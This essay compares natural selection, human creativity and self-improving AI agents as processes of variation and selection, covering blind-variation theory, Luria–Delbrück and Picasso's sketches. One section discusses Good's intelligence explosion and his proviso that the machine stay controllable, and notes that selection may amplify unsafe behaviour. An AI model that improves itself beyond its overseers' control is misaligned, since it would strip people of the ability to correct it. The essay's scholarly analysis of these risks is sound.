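# Evolution, human creativity and self-improving AI as forms of trial and selection

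## The three processes being compared

Natural selection, human creative work and the self-improvement of AI programs follow the same basic pattern. New variants appear, some do better than others, and the better ones remain as the starting point for more variants. Biologists since Charles Darwin have used this pattern to explain how living things come to fit their surroundings. Psychologists have applied it to how people work out ideas, and engineers now use it in programs that rewrite their own code. Some writers also use it in forecasts about AI. Evolution produced human intelligence, and they take that as a guide to what a faster process of the same kind would do.

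Variation is the production of new candidates, such as mutations, ideas or edits to a program. Selection is any process that keeps or multiplies some candidates rather than others according to how well they do. Retention is the storing of selected candidates so that later ones can build on them. None of these definitions mentions genes. The psychologist Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, points out that Alexander Bain published a similar account of thought in 1855, before Darwin had made his theory public.

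### Bacteria, a composer and a program

Biology has the strictest version of the scheme. The geneticist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour. The different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments. Fitness (expected reproductive success) is heritable, meaning that parents' contributions to future generations correlate with those of their offspring. While all three hold, the population evolves. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the process. Lewontin's later wording, quoted in the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, names the three conditions variation, heredity and differential fitness, and presents them as necessary and sufficient.

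Lewontin's principles leave out much that people associate with Darwin, including competition for scarce food. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. The principles also don't specify how inheritance works, so a population could evolve through cultural transmission as well as through genes. The hardest condition to meet is that fitness must be heritable. For example, when individuals with two different versions of a gene do best, a population can settle into a stable mixture of the two versions. Individuals still differ and leave different numbers of offspring, but a parent's fitness no longer predicts that of its offspring, so the mixture doesn't change.

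Suppose somebody adds a drug to a flask of bacteria. Errors in copying DNA make the cells vary, and a few happen to carry a change that lets them grow despite the drug. The drug selects these cells by killing or slowing the rest. Their DNA retains the change and passes it to their descendants. One round is one cell division, which takes tens of minutes for fast-growing species in good conditions.

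The arithmetic is easiest to see in something simpler than a cell. Lewontin describes experiments by Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues, who let RNA molecules replicate in a test tube that held only a copying enzyme and the chemical building blocks. One mutant RNA resisted a chemical that slows copying. With that chemical present, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0 minutes; without it, both doubled every minute. If two types double in $a$ and $b$ minutes, then over $t$ minutes the ratio of the first to the second grows by a factor of

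$$2^{\,t\left(\frac{1}{a}-\frac{1}{b}\right)}.$$

On the measured figures, the ratio doubles about every 3.9 minutes. A mutant that began as one molecule in a million would become as common as the ordinary type in a little under eighty minutes, if the ingredients lasted. Without the chemical, the exponent is zero and the mutant stays at one in a million. The mutant is therefore fitter only in particular surroundings, and the same is true of a resistant bacterium.

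A composer working on a theme goes through a similar process. She varies a phrase, at the keyboard or only in her head, and selects among the versions by ear and judgement. She retains the chosen versions in the manuscript and in her memory. A round may last a few seconds, for a turn of melody that she drops at once, or several months, for a complete draft that she sets aside. Simonton, who builds on the psychologist Donald Campbell's 1960 theory of blind variation and selective retention, calls the variants "thought trials" and stresses that the creator judges them before any audience does. The test can also take place outside the creator's head. Thomas Edison needed a lamp filament that met several specifications at once, and the filaments he tried often failed on one of them, such as durability.

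Lewontin's principles apply only loosely to the composer. Her drafts do not literally reproduce, so an accepted draft has no more offspring than a rejected one. She simply keeps the drafts she selects, whereas selection in the flask multiplies the successful candidates. A revision does usually resemble the draft it revises, which is roughly similar to heredity.

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a good small example of self-improving AI. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it open files, run commands and change code, and this one worked on its own software. Each round began with tests of the current version, and the results went into an archive of earlier versions and their scores. The best version so far then looked through the archive, picked an improvement and wrote the code for it. Correct answers counted for half of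 the score, and low cost and short running time for a quarter each. Each round of editing could take on the order of an hour, not counting the tests, and fifteen rounds cost roughly 7,000 dollars in language model fees.

Only the software around the language model changed. Early versions could change a file only by overwriting all of it, and the agent soon wrote itself tools for changing just the relevant lines. On fifty software-repair tasks, the success rate rose from 17% at the start to 53% in the fourteenth round, but not steadily. The first edit lowered it to 14%, and the thirteenth version scored only 27% after several versions had scored in the forties. A poor edit did little lasting harm, because the next one started from the best version in the archive. With only fifty tasks, a score near one half has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the smaller ups and downs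 may be chance, but the overall rise is too large to explain that way.

Designers of these programs often use biological terms. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, calls one kind of edit a clonal mutation and another a cross-lineage hybridization. Such terms can obscure how much a round of biological evolution differs from a round in these programs. A flask may hold billions of cells, so a single round tests a huge number of candidates, nearly all of them useless. The coding agent tried one candidate per round, and the model that proposed it had first read the earlier results.

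### Solutions, solvers and improvers

A composer can improve a sonata, become a better composer, or find a better way of practising. These are improvements at three levels: to a solution, to the solver that produces solutions, and to the process that improves the solver. Comparisons between evolution and AI often shift between these levels, so it matters which one a writer means. A program that finds a faster sorting method has improved a solution, but it may be no better at searching than before.

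A little notation makes the difference exact. Write $s_t$ for the solver after $t$ rounds, $e_t$ for what happened when it was tried out, and $\varphi_t$ for the procedure that turns this experience into the next solver:

$$s_{t+1}=\varphi_t(s_t,e_t).$$

In ordinary learning, the solver changes but the procedure does not, so $\varphi_{t+1}=\varphi_t$. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review about robots, describes learning by a fixed process in this way. A robot may practise grasping for months under one learning rule and become very good at it without leaving the second level. Recursive self-improvement begins when the system revises $\varphi$ itself, keeps the revision and uses it in later rounds, thereby improving the abilities it uses to make further improvements.

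*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses nearly the same division as the one above, moving from better artifacts under a fixed loop, to changes in the agent, to changes in the process that generates future changes. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) starts at a lower level, with improvements that last for only one episode, so its first dividing line is whether improvements are retained. Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 taxonomy, as reported in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), starts with programs that alter their own code without getting better at anything, such as viruses that change form. It then distinguishes "weak" recursive self-improvement, which works inside a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns, from a "strong" kind that improves the capability to improve. Only the strong kind meets the definition above, so two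 papers can agree on everything a system does but disagree about whether it is recursively self-improving. In July 2026, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* held that no deployed system had convincingly reached the strong kind.

The coding agent shows why the question can be hard to settle. Its edits improved the solver, which puts it at least at the second level. But the same software also did the editing, and a better tool for changing files should help with the next self-edit as much as with a repair task. Robeyns and colleagues hoped for this reason that the gains would compound, but a rising score cannot establish that they did. According to *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, which discusses this agent, whether its edits count as recursive depends on their effects on later updates. Testing this would require giving the old and new versions equally capable agents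 to improve and comparing the results.

Coding is also a favourable case. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe that an agent that gets better at writing poetry does not necessarily get better at rewriting its own code. They therefore made the self-editing procedure part of the code that the agent may edit. The language model and the tests still stayed fixed, as did, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which version to build on. The researchers do not claim to have established self-accelerating improvement.

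In bacteria, a resistant cell belongs to the first two levels at once, because it is both the answer to the drug and the parent of the next variants. The third level would be a heritable change in how the lineage produces variation, which is quite different from resistance to one drug.

### The intelligence explosion and the three claims

The statistician Good (1965) gave the classic account of where recursive self-improvement might lead in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, before any program could attempt it. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design still better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. People would not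 need to invent anything after the first such machine, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

Good considered it fairly probable that if somebody could build a machine of ordinary human ability, doubling the expense would make it ultraintelligent, so the first step need not be large. His argument doesn't establish how large the later steps would be. A machine that surpasses human designers can build a better machine than humans could, but each new machine may still improve on its predecessor by less than that predecessor improved on the one before. David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky (2013) quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which says that within a certain class of systems, a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

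A self-improving AI might not need trial and selection, since it could design its successor by reasoning alone. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) judged such proofs impossible in practice and used coding tests instead. They compared this to biological evolution, in which mutations are also tried without being verified in advance. When self-improvement proceeds by testing, evolution looks like a precedent for it, and writers have used that precedent to support three claims.

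One claim is that intelligence can arise by search, through the repeated production and testing of candidates, without a designer who understands how intelligence works. Human intelligence arose this way. Zhang and colleagues have something similar in mind when they hope to emulate evolution's movement towards complexity and a greater capacity to evolve.

Another question is how quickly machine intelligence will grow once it contributes to its own improvement. Yudkowsky treats this as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment and borrows a quantity from nuclear physics, the average number $k$ of further neutrons that one neutron produces. If $k$ for improvements is below one, each gain leads to a smaller one and the process fizzles. If it is slightly above one, the process resembles economic growth, and if it is far above one, the result is an explosion. He uses hominid evolution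 as evidence about which of these to expect. But human history contains more than one process that could serve as the model. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes to an AI system's design, which it likens to genetic evolution, from the accumulation of data and tools, which it likens to culture, and from the division of labour among many agents. It credits culture with much more of the recent growth in human abilities than genes, because genetic evolution is slow.

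The last claim is about the direction in which a self-improving system will develop. Selection favours whatever passes the test, and the test may not match what anyone intended. In the flask, the test is growth in the presence of the drug. For the agent that Robeyns and colleagues built, low cost and speed made up half of the test. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* examines how selection and inheritance could sustain or amplify unsafe behaviour from one round to the next. Good's proviso that the machine be docile also concerns direction, and his argument for the explosion gives no reason to expect that the machine will meet it.

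## What it means for variation to be blind

Selection can only act on the candidates that variation supplies, and the three processes produce their candidates in different ways. A mutation that protects a bacterium from a drug does not arise because it offers protection. A composer revises a phrase because she has heard what is wrong with it, and the coding agent looked through its earlier results before each edit. Writers usually describe this difference by asking whether variation is blind, but they don't all mean the same thing by "blind".

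### Four senses of "blind"

Variation is random when it comes from a chance process, so nobody can predict the next candidate. It is equally probable when every candidate has the same chance of appearing. It is unguided by need when a candidate's chance of appearing does not depend on whether it will be useful. "Blind" can also mean that whoever makes a trial does not know beforehand how it will turn out.

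Simple cases show that these senses differ. A loaded die gives random results that are not equally probable. A radar beam sweeps the sky in a fixed order, not at random, but it covers every direction equally, wherever the aircraft are. The slides *Creativity and Discovery as Blind Variation* (2015) use such a scan as an example of blind search, with equal probabilities but unequal utilities. If someone knows which of six doors hides a prize but throws a fair die to choose one, the choice is random and unguided but not made in ignorance.

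Variation is blind in the strict sense when it is not guided by need, which is what biologists mean when they call mutations undirected. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, quotes a precise definition by the philosopher Elliott Sober. Given two forms of a gene, A and a, mutation is directed towards a if a change from A to a is more probable than the reverse because a is fitter. Some sites in DNA mutate far more often than others, but that bias would count as direction only if the usefulness of the results explained it. Mutation is still undirected if the more probable change just happens to be the more useful one. Simonton imagines a person who habitually calls heads on a coin that somebody has loaded towards heads without her knowledge. Her guesses are blind even though they are usually right.

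In 1960 Campbell gave the word "blind" two "connotations". One is that variations are independent of the conditions in which they occur. The other is that a correct trial is no more likely at one point in a series than at another, and no more likely than any particular incorrect trial. This last condition comes close to equal probability. *The trial-and-error method*, a page on the Principia Cybernetica Web site, explains "blind or random" as meaning that all possible choices are equally probable. Mutations would not be blind by that standard. *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited* (Kronfeldner, 2010) separates undirected, random and unjustified variation, and lists equal probability among the misunderstandings of blindness.

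Experiments can go wrong for the same reason. In 2022 Simonton, who had himself once equated blind variation with random variation, discussed a study in which Malthouse and colleagues exposed people to randomness to see whether it made them more creative. They found no effect. Campbell's theory does not require random variation, so the result is little evidence for or against it.

### The experiment of Luria and Delbrück

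Whether need guides mutation is an empirical question. When an experimenter spreads bacteria on a plate covered with a virus that kills them, a few cells usually survive and grow into resistant colonies. These cells may have mutated before they met the virus, or contact with the virus may have made a small fraction of the cells resistant. A single plate looks the same in either case.

In 1943 the biologist Salvador Luria and the physicist Max Delbrück found a way to tell the two explanations apart. They grew many separate small cultures of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, each from a few cells, and then spread samples from them on plates with the virus. If contact with the virus causes resistance, every cell has the same tiny chance of becoming resistant, whatever its ancestry. The number of resistant colonies should then follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean.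 If mutations occur during growth, earlier ones leave more resistant descendants, about $2^g$ for a mutation $g$ generations before the end. Most cultures should then contain few or no resistant cells, and an occasional culture with an early mutation should contain very many.

In one run of twenty cultures, eleven gave no resistant colonies. The other nine gave 1, 1, 3, 5, 5, 6, 35, 64 and 107. The mean is about 11, and the variance is above 700. A Poisson distribution with that mean would produce a count of zero about once in 85,000 cultures. Luria and Delbrück also took ten samples from one large culture to check that their counting method did not create the scatter. Those counts ranged from 13 to 26, and their variance of about 18 was close to their mean of 16.7, as the Poisson distribution predicts.

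The resistant cells therefore came mostly from mutations that happened before the virus was present, so the need for resistance cannot have caused them. The experiment does not show that all mutations are equally probable or that they lack physical causes. It also tested only one trait, and the virus kills sensitive cells too quickly for a slower response to develop. In 1952 Joshua and Esther Lederberg supported the conclusion more directly by isolating resistant bacteria from lines that had never been exposed to the virus.

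### Campbell's argument that discovery needs blind trials

Nobody expects a bacterium to foresee which mutation it will need. People do have foresight, so it is much less obvious that their thinking depends on blind trials. Campbell offered no experiments for this claim and, as Simonton complains, no formal proof. His reasoning still has a definite structure:

1. A step beyond present knowledge is a step whose outcome present knowledge does not settle.
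2. Present knowledge therefore cannot pick out the successful step in advance. If it could, the person would already know what the step was supposed to reveal.
3. Somebody who takes such a step must try alternatives without knowing which will succeed.
4. The trials add to knowledge only if something separates successes from failures and keeps the successes.
5. Every genuine gain in knowledge therefore depends, at some level, on blind variation and selective retention.

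Campbell's argument is an answer to the puzzle in Plato's dialogue *Meno* of how anyone can search for something without already knowing what it is. On his account, a searcher needs only a way to recognise a good answer when it turns up.

The inference from the second premise to the conclusion is doubtful, because present knowledge may fail to pick out the right step and still help greatly in finding it. For example, Simonton describes James Watson, in his work on the structure of DNA, trying out models to see how the four bases pair up, knowing that one of four arrangements had to work. If one of $N$ candidates works and a searcher tests them in an arbitrary order without repeats, the average number of tests is $(N+1)/2$, which for Watson's four arrangements is 2.5. Erwin Chargaff had already reported that DNA contains as much adenine as thymine, and as much guanine as cytosine. According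 to Simonton, this clue would have made Watson's search far more sighted, but Watson did not use it.

Campbell's premises show that knowledge cannot fully guide a discovery, so variation is blind in the sense that people do not know the outcome in advance. The premises leave open whether useful ideas are more likely to occur to people than useless ones, and so whether variation is also blind in the sense of being unguided by need. Campbell later tried to replace "blind" with "unjustified", which fits his argument better and alludes to Plato's discussion of knowledge as justified true belief, but other writers did not adopt the term.

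### Foresight as a store of earlier selections

People rule out most possibilities before they try anything, which seems to contradict the idea that variation is blind. A chemist looking for a new fuel, for example, doesn't test sand. Campbell accepted this, but argued that such knowledge came from earlier trials and was retained in memory. He called it a vicarious selector because it stands in for the environment, letting people reject bad candidates without testing them. Sight is also a vicarious selector, since someone who sees a wall can avoid it without first walking into it. As Principia Cybernetica Web summarises the theory, these selectors form a nested hierarchy, in which a selector that guides trials at one level can itself vary and undergo selection at another.

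In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a ladder of four kinds of creature. Suppose each kind encounters a poisonous berry. Darwinian creatures inherit their behaviour, so the ones that eat the berry die and the ones that avoid it leave descendants. A Skinnerian creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, tries the berry, falls ill and avoids it afterwards. A Popperian creature, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, checks the berry against an inner model of its surroundings and rejects it without tasting it, so selection eliminates a hypothesis instead of the animal. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use thinking tools from their culture, such as a field guide that stores the results of other people's trials.

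Mistakes do less harm on each higher step of the ladder, but a mental test is only as good as the mental model it relies on. Simonton places creators mainly on the Popperian step and notes that they return to trials in the world when that model is missing or imprecise. Edison, for example, had to test lamp filaments physically.

Stored knowledge can also mislead. Campbell discussed the Logic Theorist, a 1950s program by Herbert Simon and his colleagues that searched for proofs in logic. One of its rules of thumb was to keep transformations that made a formula more similar to the desired result and discard those that made it less similar. This shortened the search enormously but ruled out every proof that must first move away from its goal. The blog post *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020) quotes Campbell's comment that, beyond applying such partial truths, "new discoveries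 must be produced by a blind generation of alternatives". Bruce Neilson takes Campbell to mean that the rule itself counts as blind because it may be wrong. In response, the post reads Campbell as saying that the rule is guidance and only the search among the remaining possibilities is blind. This seems the better interpretation, since Campbell calls the rule "already achieved wisdom" and denies that it explains an innovative solution.

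Stein and Lipton defend the comparison with biology in a related way in *Where guesses come from* (1989). They agree that rules of thumb direct much of human guessing, but liken these rules to preadaptations, existing structures that evolution later puts to a new use. Both scientists and evolution build on what already exists. Feathers, for instance, probably kept animals warm before any animal used them to fly.

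Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Principle of Blind Variation* follows Campbell in postulating that earlier blind trials can explain every case of guided variation. This claim covers the whole history of knowledge, so nobody could check it case by case. Even if it is true, we can infer little from it about how many blind trials a particular person needs today. A chemist whose training draws on centuries of failed experiments may still solve her next problem on the second attempt.

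### Simonton's measures

Sightedness is the degree to which useful candidates appear more often because their usefulness is already known. In 2013 Simonton proposed a way to calculate it, and a matching measure of creativity, from three numbers between 0 and 1. For a given idea, $p$ is the initial probability that the person will produce it, $u$ is the utility it finally proves to have, and $v$ is how well the person knows that utility beforehand. All three describe one individual, so an idea can be highly creative for someone even if other people had it long ago. The sightedness $s$ and creativity $c$ of the idea are

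$$s=p\,u\,v,\qquad c=(1-p)\,u\,(1-v).$$

Simonton treats $1-p$ as originality and $1-v$ as surprise. He multiplies both by usefulness to measure creativity, so an idea that is entirely unoriginal, useless or obvious has no creativity. The Pelton water wheel shows why he separates originality from surprise. Two people invented it independently, one by adapting an earlier device and the other after a chance event. Simonton rates the two inventions as equally original and useful, but only the second surprised its inventor.

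A classic experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier illustrates what the measures should distinguish. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart to reach at once. Lengthening one of them with an extension cord was an obvious solution. Few people thought of tying pliers to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum, and most of those who did needed a hint.

Suppose both ideas work perfectly, so $u=1$, and that $p=v=0.9$ for the obvious idea and $p=v=0.1$ for the pendulum. The obvious idea has a sightedness of $0.9\times1\times0.9=0.81$ and a creativity of $0.1\times1\times0.1=0.01$. The pendulum has a sightedness of 0.01 and a creativity of 0.81.

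Simonton concludes that creativity and sightedness are inversely related, and that highly creative ideas must therefore come from largely blind variation. But he built the inverse relation into his formulas. With utility held fixed, a higher $p$ or $v$ can raise $s$ but never lower it, and can lower $c$ but never raise it. The limit this sets is exact. Every possible idea satisfies

$$\sqrt{s}+\sqrt{c}\;\le\;\sqrt{u}\;\le\;1,$$

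which follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. An idea with a sightedness of 0.81 therefore cannot have a creativity above 0.01, and no experiment could find an exception.

Simonton anticipated the complaint and tried leaving $v$ out of both formulas, to show that the result does not depend on it. The scores then become $s=pu$ and $c=(1-p)u$. The inverse relation still holds, but only because the two scores always add up to the utility $u$.

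Simonton also denies that his theory is a tautology like "all bachelors are unmarried men". He points out that a plot of creativity against sightedness is roughly triangular, with uniformly low creativity at the sighted end and everything from worthless to brilliant ideas at the blind end. This explains why a creator who works blind needs to select. However, he obtained the plot by simulating combinations of $p$, $u$ and $v$, and its upper edge is the inequality above, so the shape follows from the definitions, even if few people would have guessed it.

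The same doubt applies to Campbell's original claim. The chapter *Universal Selection Theory* concedes that a selection theory of knowledge may be true by definition when its defenders say that new knowledge "of necessity" comes from blind trials. It adds that this would not make the theory false, and that a refutable version is still possible. For Simonton's version, only studies of creators can answer the factual questions of whether the ideas that people judge creative tend to have low values of $p$ and $v$, and whether their creators produced many useless ideas along the way.

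### Guided and blind at once

The psychologist Robert Sternberg has long objected that creative people do not vary their ideas blindly. They choose problems deliberately and bring purpose and knowledge to them, which he thinks the theory leaves out. He once called the theory a "conventional religious faith". In 2022 Simonton replied that the theory requires creators to have strong intentions, because only a determined person goes on after many failures. This answers the objection about purpose, since Edison could badly want a working lamp without knowing which filament would work. But Sternberg is still right that variation is sighted to the extent that a creator's knowledge makes good ideas more likely than bad ones.

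Kronfeldner makes the objection more precisely. She argues that hypotheses are guided, and that all attempts to preserve the likeness to Darwinian evolution despite this fail, one of them because it makes the likeness trivial. She also holds that direction comes in degrees but undirectedness doesn't, because it is the absence of any direction. Simonton replied that eyesight can be more or less bad, so blindness does come in degrees. This is mostly a dispute about words, since Kronfeldner uses "undirected" to mean having no direction at all and Simonton uses "blind" to include poor sight. Both accept that an idea can be partly directed, and Kronfeldner herself concludes that the disagreement is about how to interpret the facts in Darwinian terms, not about the facts.

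By 2022 Simonton had given up much of what his critics disliked. He regretted calling the theory Darwinian, and he changed his measure of blindness from $1-s$, his 2013 definition, to $1-v$, which depends only on what the creator knows in advance. The extreme cases he discusses show why this is an improvement.

| Case | $p$ | $u$ | $v$ | $1-s$ (2013) | $1-v$ (2022) | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
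| Routine solution by an expert | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Idea the expert knows to be useless | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Confident prediction that fails | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lucky guess | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Aimless tinkering without result | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Highly creative idea | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A modern chemist who ignores phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released, knows that the idea is useless, yet the older formula gives it the maximum blindness score of 1. Simonton had avoided this in 2013 by excluding ideas that people know to be useless, but an idea that someone is only 90% sure is useless would still have scored 1. The newer formula gives that idea 0.1.

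The change also makes the role of the definitions clearer. Creativity contains $1-v$ as a factor, so it can never exceed blindness. Simonton acknowledges that anyone can reject the theory by refusing to count surprise as part of creativity. He defends including it mainly by pointing out that, without $v$, nobody could tell a lucky guess from expertise.

His most useful example for the dispute with Kronfeldner is in the middle of the scale. If $p=v=0.5$ and $u=1$, sightedness and creativity are both 0.25, and he describes the idea as equally guided and blind. Success then changes the values for the next attempt. Archimedes could not have predicted what he would learn from his bath, but afterwards he knew that the method worked and could use it at once. A blind trial thus guided later ones, which broadly fits Campbell's account of stored selections.

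Blindness is therefore a matter of degree, and the degree affects how many trials a search takes. Suppose one candidate in a thousand would solve a problem. A searcher who draws candidates at random needs a thousand trials on average. Someone whose knowledge raises the chance of success to one in ten needs only ten on average, although she still can't tell beforehand which trial will succeed. The resistance mutations that Luria and Delbrück studied are near the blind end of this scale, while composers and language models that propose edits to programs are further from it.

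## Whether human creativity works by trial and selection

If creative people cannot tell in advance which of their ideas will succeed, they should produce many failures, and their successes should come at unpredictable points. Psychologists have looked for this pattern in the sketches for one famous painting, in the careers of scientists and artists, and in laboratory tasks. They have found many failures, but it is much harder to show that blind variation produced them.

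### The sketches for *Guernica*

Pablo Picasso painted *Guernica* in the spring of 1937, after German and Italian aircraft bombed the Basque town of that name. He left 45 numbered and dated sketches, so researchers can follow his work almost day by day. In 2007 Simonton used them for a test, which the psychologist Liane Gabora describes and criticises in *An Analysis of the ‘Blind Variation and Selective Retention’ Theory of Creativity* (2011). Simonton separated the figures in the sketches, which gave him 79 images, and asked participants to put them in the order that best showed progress towards the finished painting. The participants agreed well, with a coefficient of 0.85.

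Picasso's sketches of the figures moved towards the painting and away from it again, whereas steady refinement would have brought each version closer. In one sketch, the mother carries her dead child up a ladder, an idea that Picasso dropped. Simonton takes such backtracking as a sign of blindness, since an artist who could foresee the result would not have needed the detour. The slides *Creativity and Discovery as Blind Variation* add that if many steps go the wrong way, the ones that did bring Picasso closer may have been lucky guesses.

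If the order of $n$ sketches had nothing to do with progress, half of the $n-1$ steps from one sketch to the next would lead backwards on average. For ten sketches that is 4.5 backward steps, while steady refinement would give none. Finding that progress was not steady shows only that there was at least one backward step, so Picasso's search could still have been guided to a large extent. Some of the backward steps may also come from disagreement among the participants who rated the sketches. If 0.85 is a reliability coefficient, this disagreement accounts for about 15% of the variation in the scores, which is enough to reverse the order of some similar sketches.

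In a comment on the study when it appeared, Robert Weisberg and Richard Hass interpreted the same sketches as planned development from earlier work. Picasso had used a bull-like head, a horse and a woman holding a lamp in his 1935 etching *Minotauromachy*. The history of the canvas also suggests a plan. On 11 May Picasso laid out a composition covering the whole surface, and he kept its rough outline for the three weeks or so the painting took, though he changed a great deal within it. He left the bull's head where it was but turned its body around, raised the horse's head on 20 May, and was still moving the fallen soldier on 4 June. Weisberg and Hass also objected that an artist can seem to be backtracking when he has only moved to another part of the picture.

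Rodica Damian and Simonton tested the influence of the etching in 2011. They took 39 images of four elements that appear in both the etching and the *Guernica* sketches, such as a figure climbing a ladder. Seven raters judged how closely each image resembled its counterpart in the etching. The resemblance rose and fell over the series, so Picasso did not simply start from the old figures and improve them step by step. This counts against a strict version of the planning account, but not against the weaker claim that his earlier work supplied most of the candidates. The etching helps to explain why Picasso tried horses and lamps, and the backtracking suggests that he could not tell which horse would suit the painting.

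Even this conclusion depends on treating resemblance to the finished work as a measure of progress, and Gabora doubts that it is one. Suppose the ladder sketch expressed Picasso's fifteenth thought about the mural and the final design his hundredth. The ladder sketch may look less like the final design than one he made after his tenth thought. But drawing it may have taught him how the mother affects the rest of the picture, which he may have needed to know to reach the final design. The sketch could then have been progress despite looking less like the finished work. Simonton's participants could not see this, because they judged only the drawings.

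In one experiment, artists and non-artists rated the quality of twenty drawings at several stages of their production. Artists had judged half of the finished drawings highly creative and the other half less so. Quality rose more slowly in the highly creative drawings, which suggests that the less creative ones developed more predictably. But quality can rise more slowly for other reasons. For example, a drawing that is already good at an early stage has less room to improve.

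### Hits and misses over a career

Simonton also looked for signs of blind variation in whole careers. Suppose that somebody produces $N$ works and $H$ of them are successes, or hits. According to the equal-odds rule, the number of hits rises with total output, but the success rate does not depend on it:

$$H=\rho N+\varepsilon.$$

Here $\rho$ is the average success rate and $\varepsilon$ is a deviation unrelated to output. If one work in ten succeeds, a composer who writes 20 pieces can expect 2 hits and one who writes 200 can expect 20. The second composer will probably be more famous, even though every piece by either composer has the same chance of success. Simonton proposed the rule in 1985, when he began to apply Campbell's theory to finished works. The rule seemed to fit the theory, because people who cannot foresee success can improve their prospects only by making more attempts.

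Showing that people who produce more work have more hits is not enough to confirm the rule. Suppose the first composer had 4 hits among his 20 pieces and the second had 20 among her 200. She has more hits, but her success rate is 10% and his is 20%, so the rule would be false. For decades, researchers assumed that a positive relation between quantity and quality meant equal odds. According to Simonton, Boris Forthmann and his colleagues showed in 2021 that it does not. Simonton also lists earlier studies that challenged the rule, including one that followed the careers of two American songwriters.

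In 2016 the network scientist Roberta Sinatra and her colleagues examined when nearly 2,900 physicists, all with careers of at least twenty years, published their most cited papers. The most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any other in a physicist's career. If a physicist published twenty of her fifty papers in her first decade, the chance that her most cited paper dates from that decade is 40%. Scientists are therefore most likely to publish their most cited paper in the years when they publish the most, whatever their age.

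The researchers who found this "random impact rule" also found large and lasting differences between scientists, although the rule is sometimes taken as evidence that discoveries are a matter of luck. In their model, a paper's citations are the product of a personal factor, which stays constant over the career, and a chance factor, which varies from paper to paper. Some scientists therefore write highly cited papers far more often than others, and chance mainly affects when a scientist's best one comes.

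Success can come at a random point in a career even when the ideas behind it were not blind. A chess master who plays a hundred games at a constant level of skill may play her finest game at any point in the series, although she chose every move with great foresight. The date of the best work is random whenever quality varies from one work to the next without a trend. The physicists' careers are evidence against a steady rise in impact with experience, but they do not show whether any physicist knew beforehand which idea would work.

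Published papers are also the wrong unit to count, because each contains many ideas that its author has already selected, and the failed attempts that would reveal blind variation are not published. Citations also depend on other people's judgements. Simonton now accepts these points. In 2022 he wrote that he had no real justification for moving from thoughts to finished products, and that the equal-odds rule should not count for or against Campbell's theory. Career data therefore cannot show whether the theory is right, even if later studies confirm the rule.

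### Producing ideas and judging them

Laboratory tasks come closer to studying single ideas. Simonton quotes the poet Paul Valéry, who thought that "it takes two to invent anything", one to make up combinations and the other to choose among them. If one mind does both jobs, it should be possible to observe them separately.

In 2012, Melissa Ellamil and her colleagues had fifteen art and design students draw ideas for book covers inside a brain scanner. The students alternated between producing ideas and evaluating them. While they produced ideas, areas in the medial temporal lobe, which is important for memory, were more active. While they evaluated ideas, areas involved in deliberate control were active together with the default network, a set of regions that is also active when the mind wanders.

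The experiment shows that people can separate the two activities when asked to, and that the brain then works somewhat differently. It doesn't show that they do so unprompted, and Gabora holds that in practice people constantly mix producing ideas with developing them further. The results also don't fit easily with a simple division of the brain into a part that proposes and a part that selects. Simonton connects the default network with mind wandering, which he regards as a source of blind variations, but in this experiment that network also took part in evaluation.

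Simonton predicts that when people work blind, the order of their ideas will be unrelated to how useful the ideas are. Laboratory studies have often found that when people list unusual uses for an everyday object, their later answers tend to be more creative than their earlier ones, which at first seems to contradict him. In 2012, for example, Roger Beaty and Paul Silvia found this pattern among 133 students who spent ten minutes listing uses for a brick.

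The conflict is smaller than it seems, because judges in such tasks give credit for originality and obvious answers come first. By Simonton's own definitions, ideas that are slow to appear count as more original, so they will tend to score as more creative even if they are no more useful. A fair test of his prediction would need separate ratings of usefulness.

Simonton also cites work by Rex Jung and colleagues in which people who produced more ideas also produced better ones. He treats this as support for trial and selection, since more trials provide more ideas to select from. But wide knowledge may give someone both more ideas and better ones. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to vary how many ideas the same people produce.

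### Gabora's objection

Gabora's main objection is that thinking lacks the features that make selection an explanation in biology. This objection would apply even if all these studies had supported Simonton. She made the central point in her comment on the *Guernica* study (Gabora, 2007) and developed it at length in a 2011 paper.

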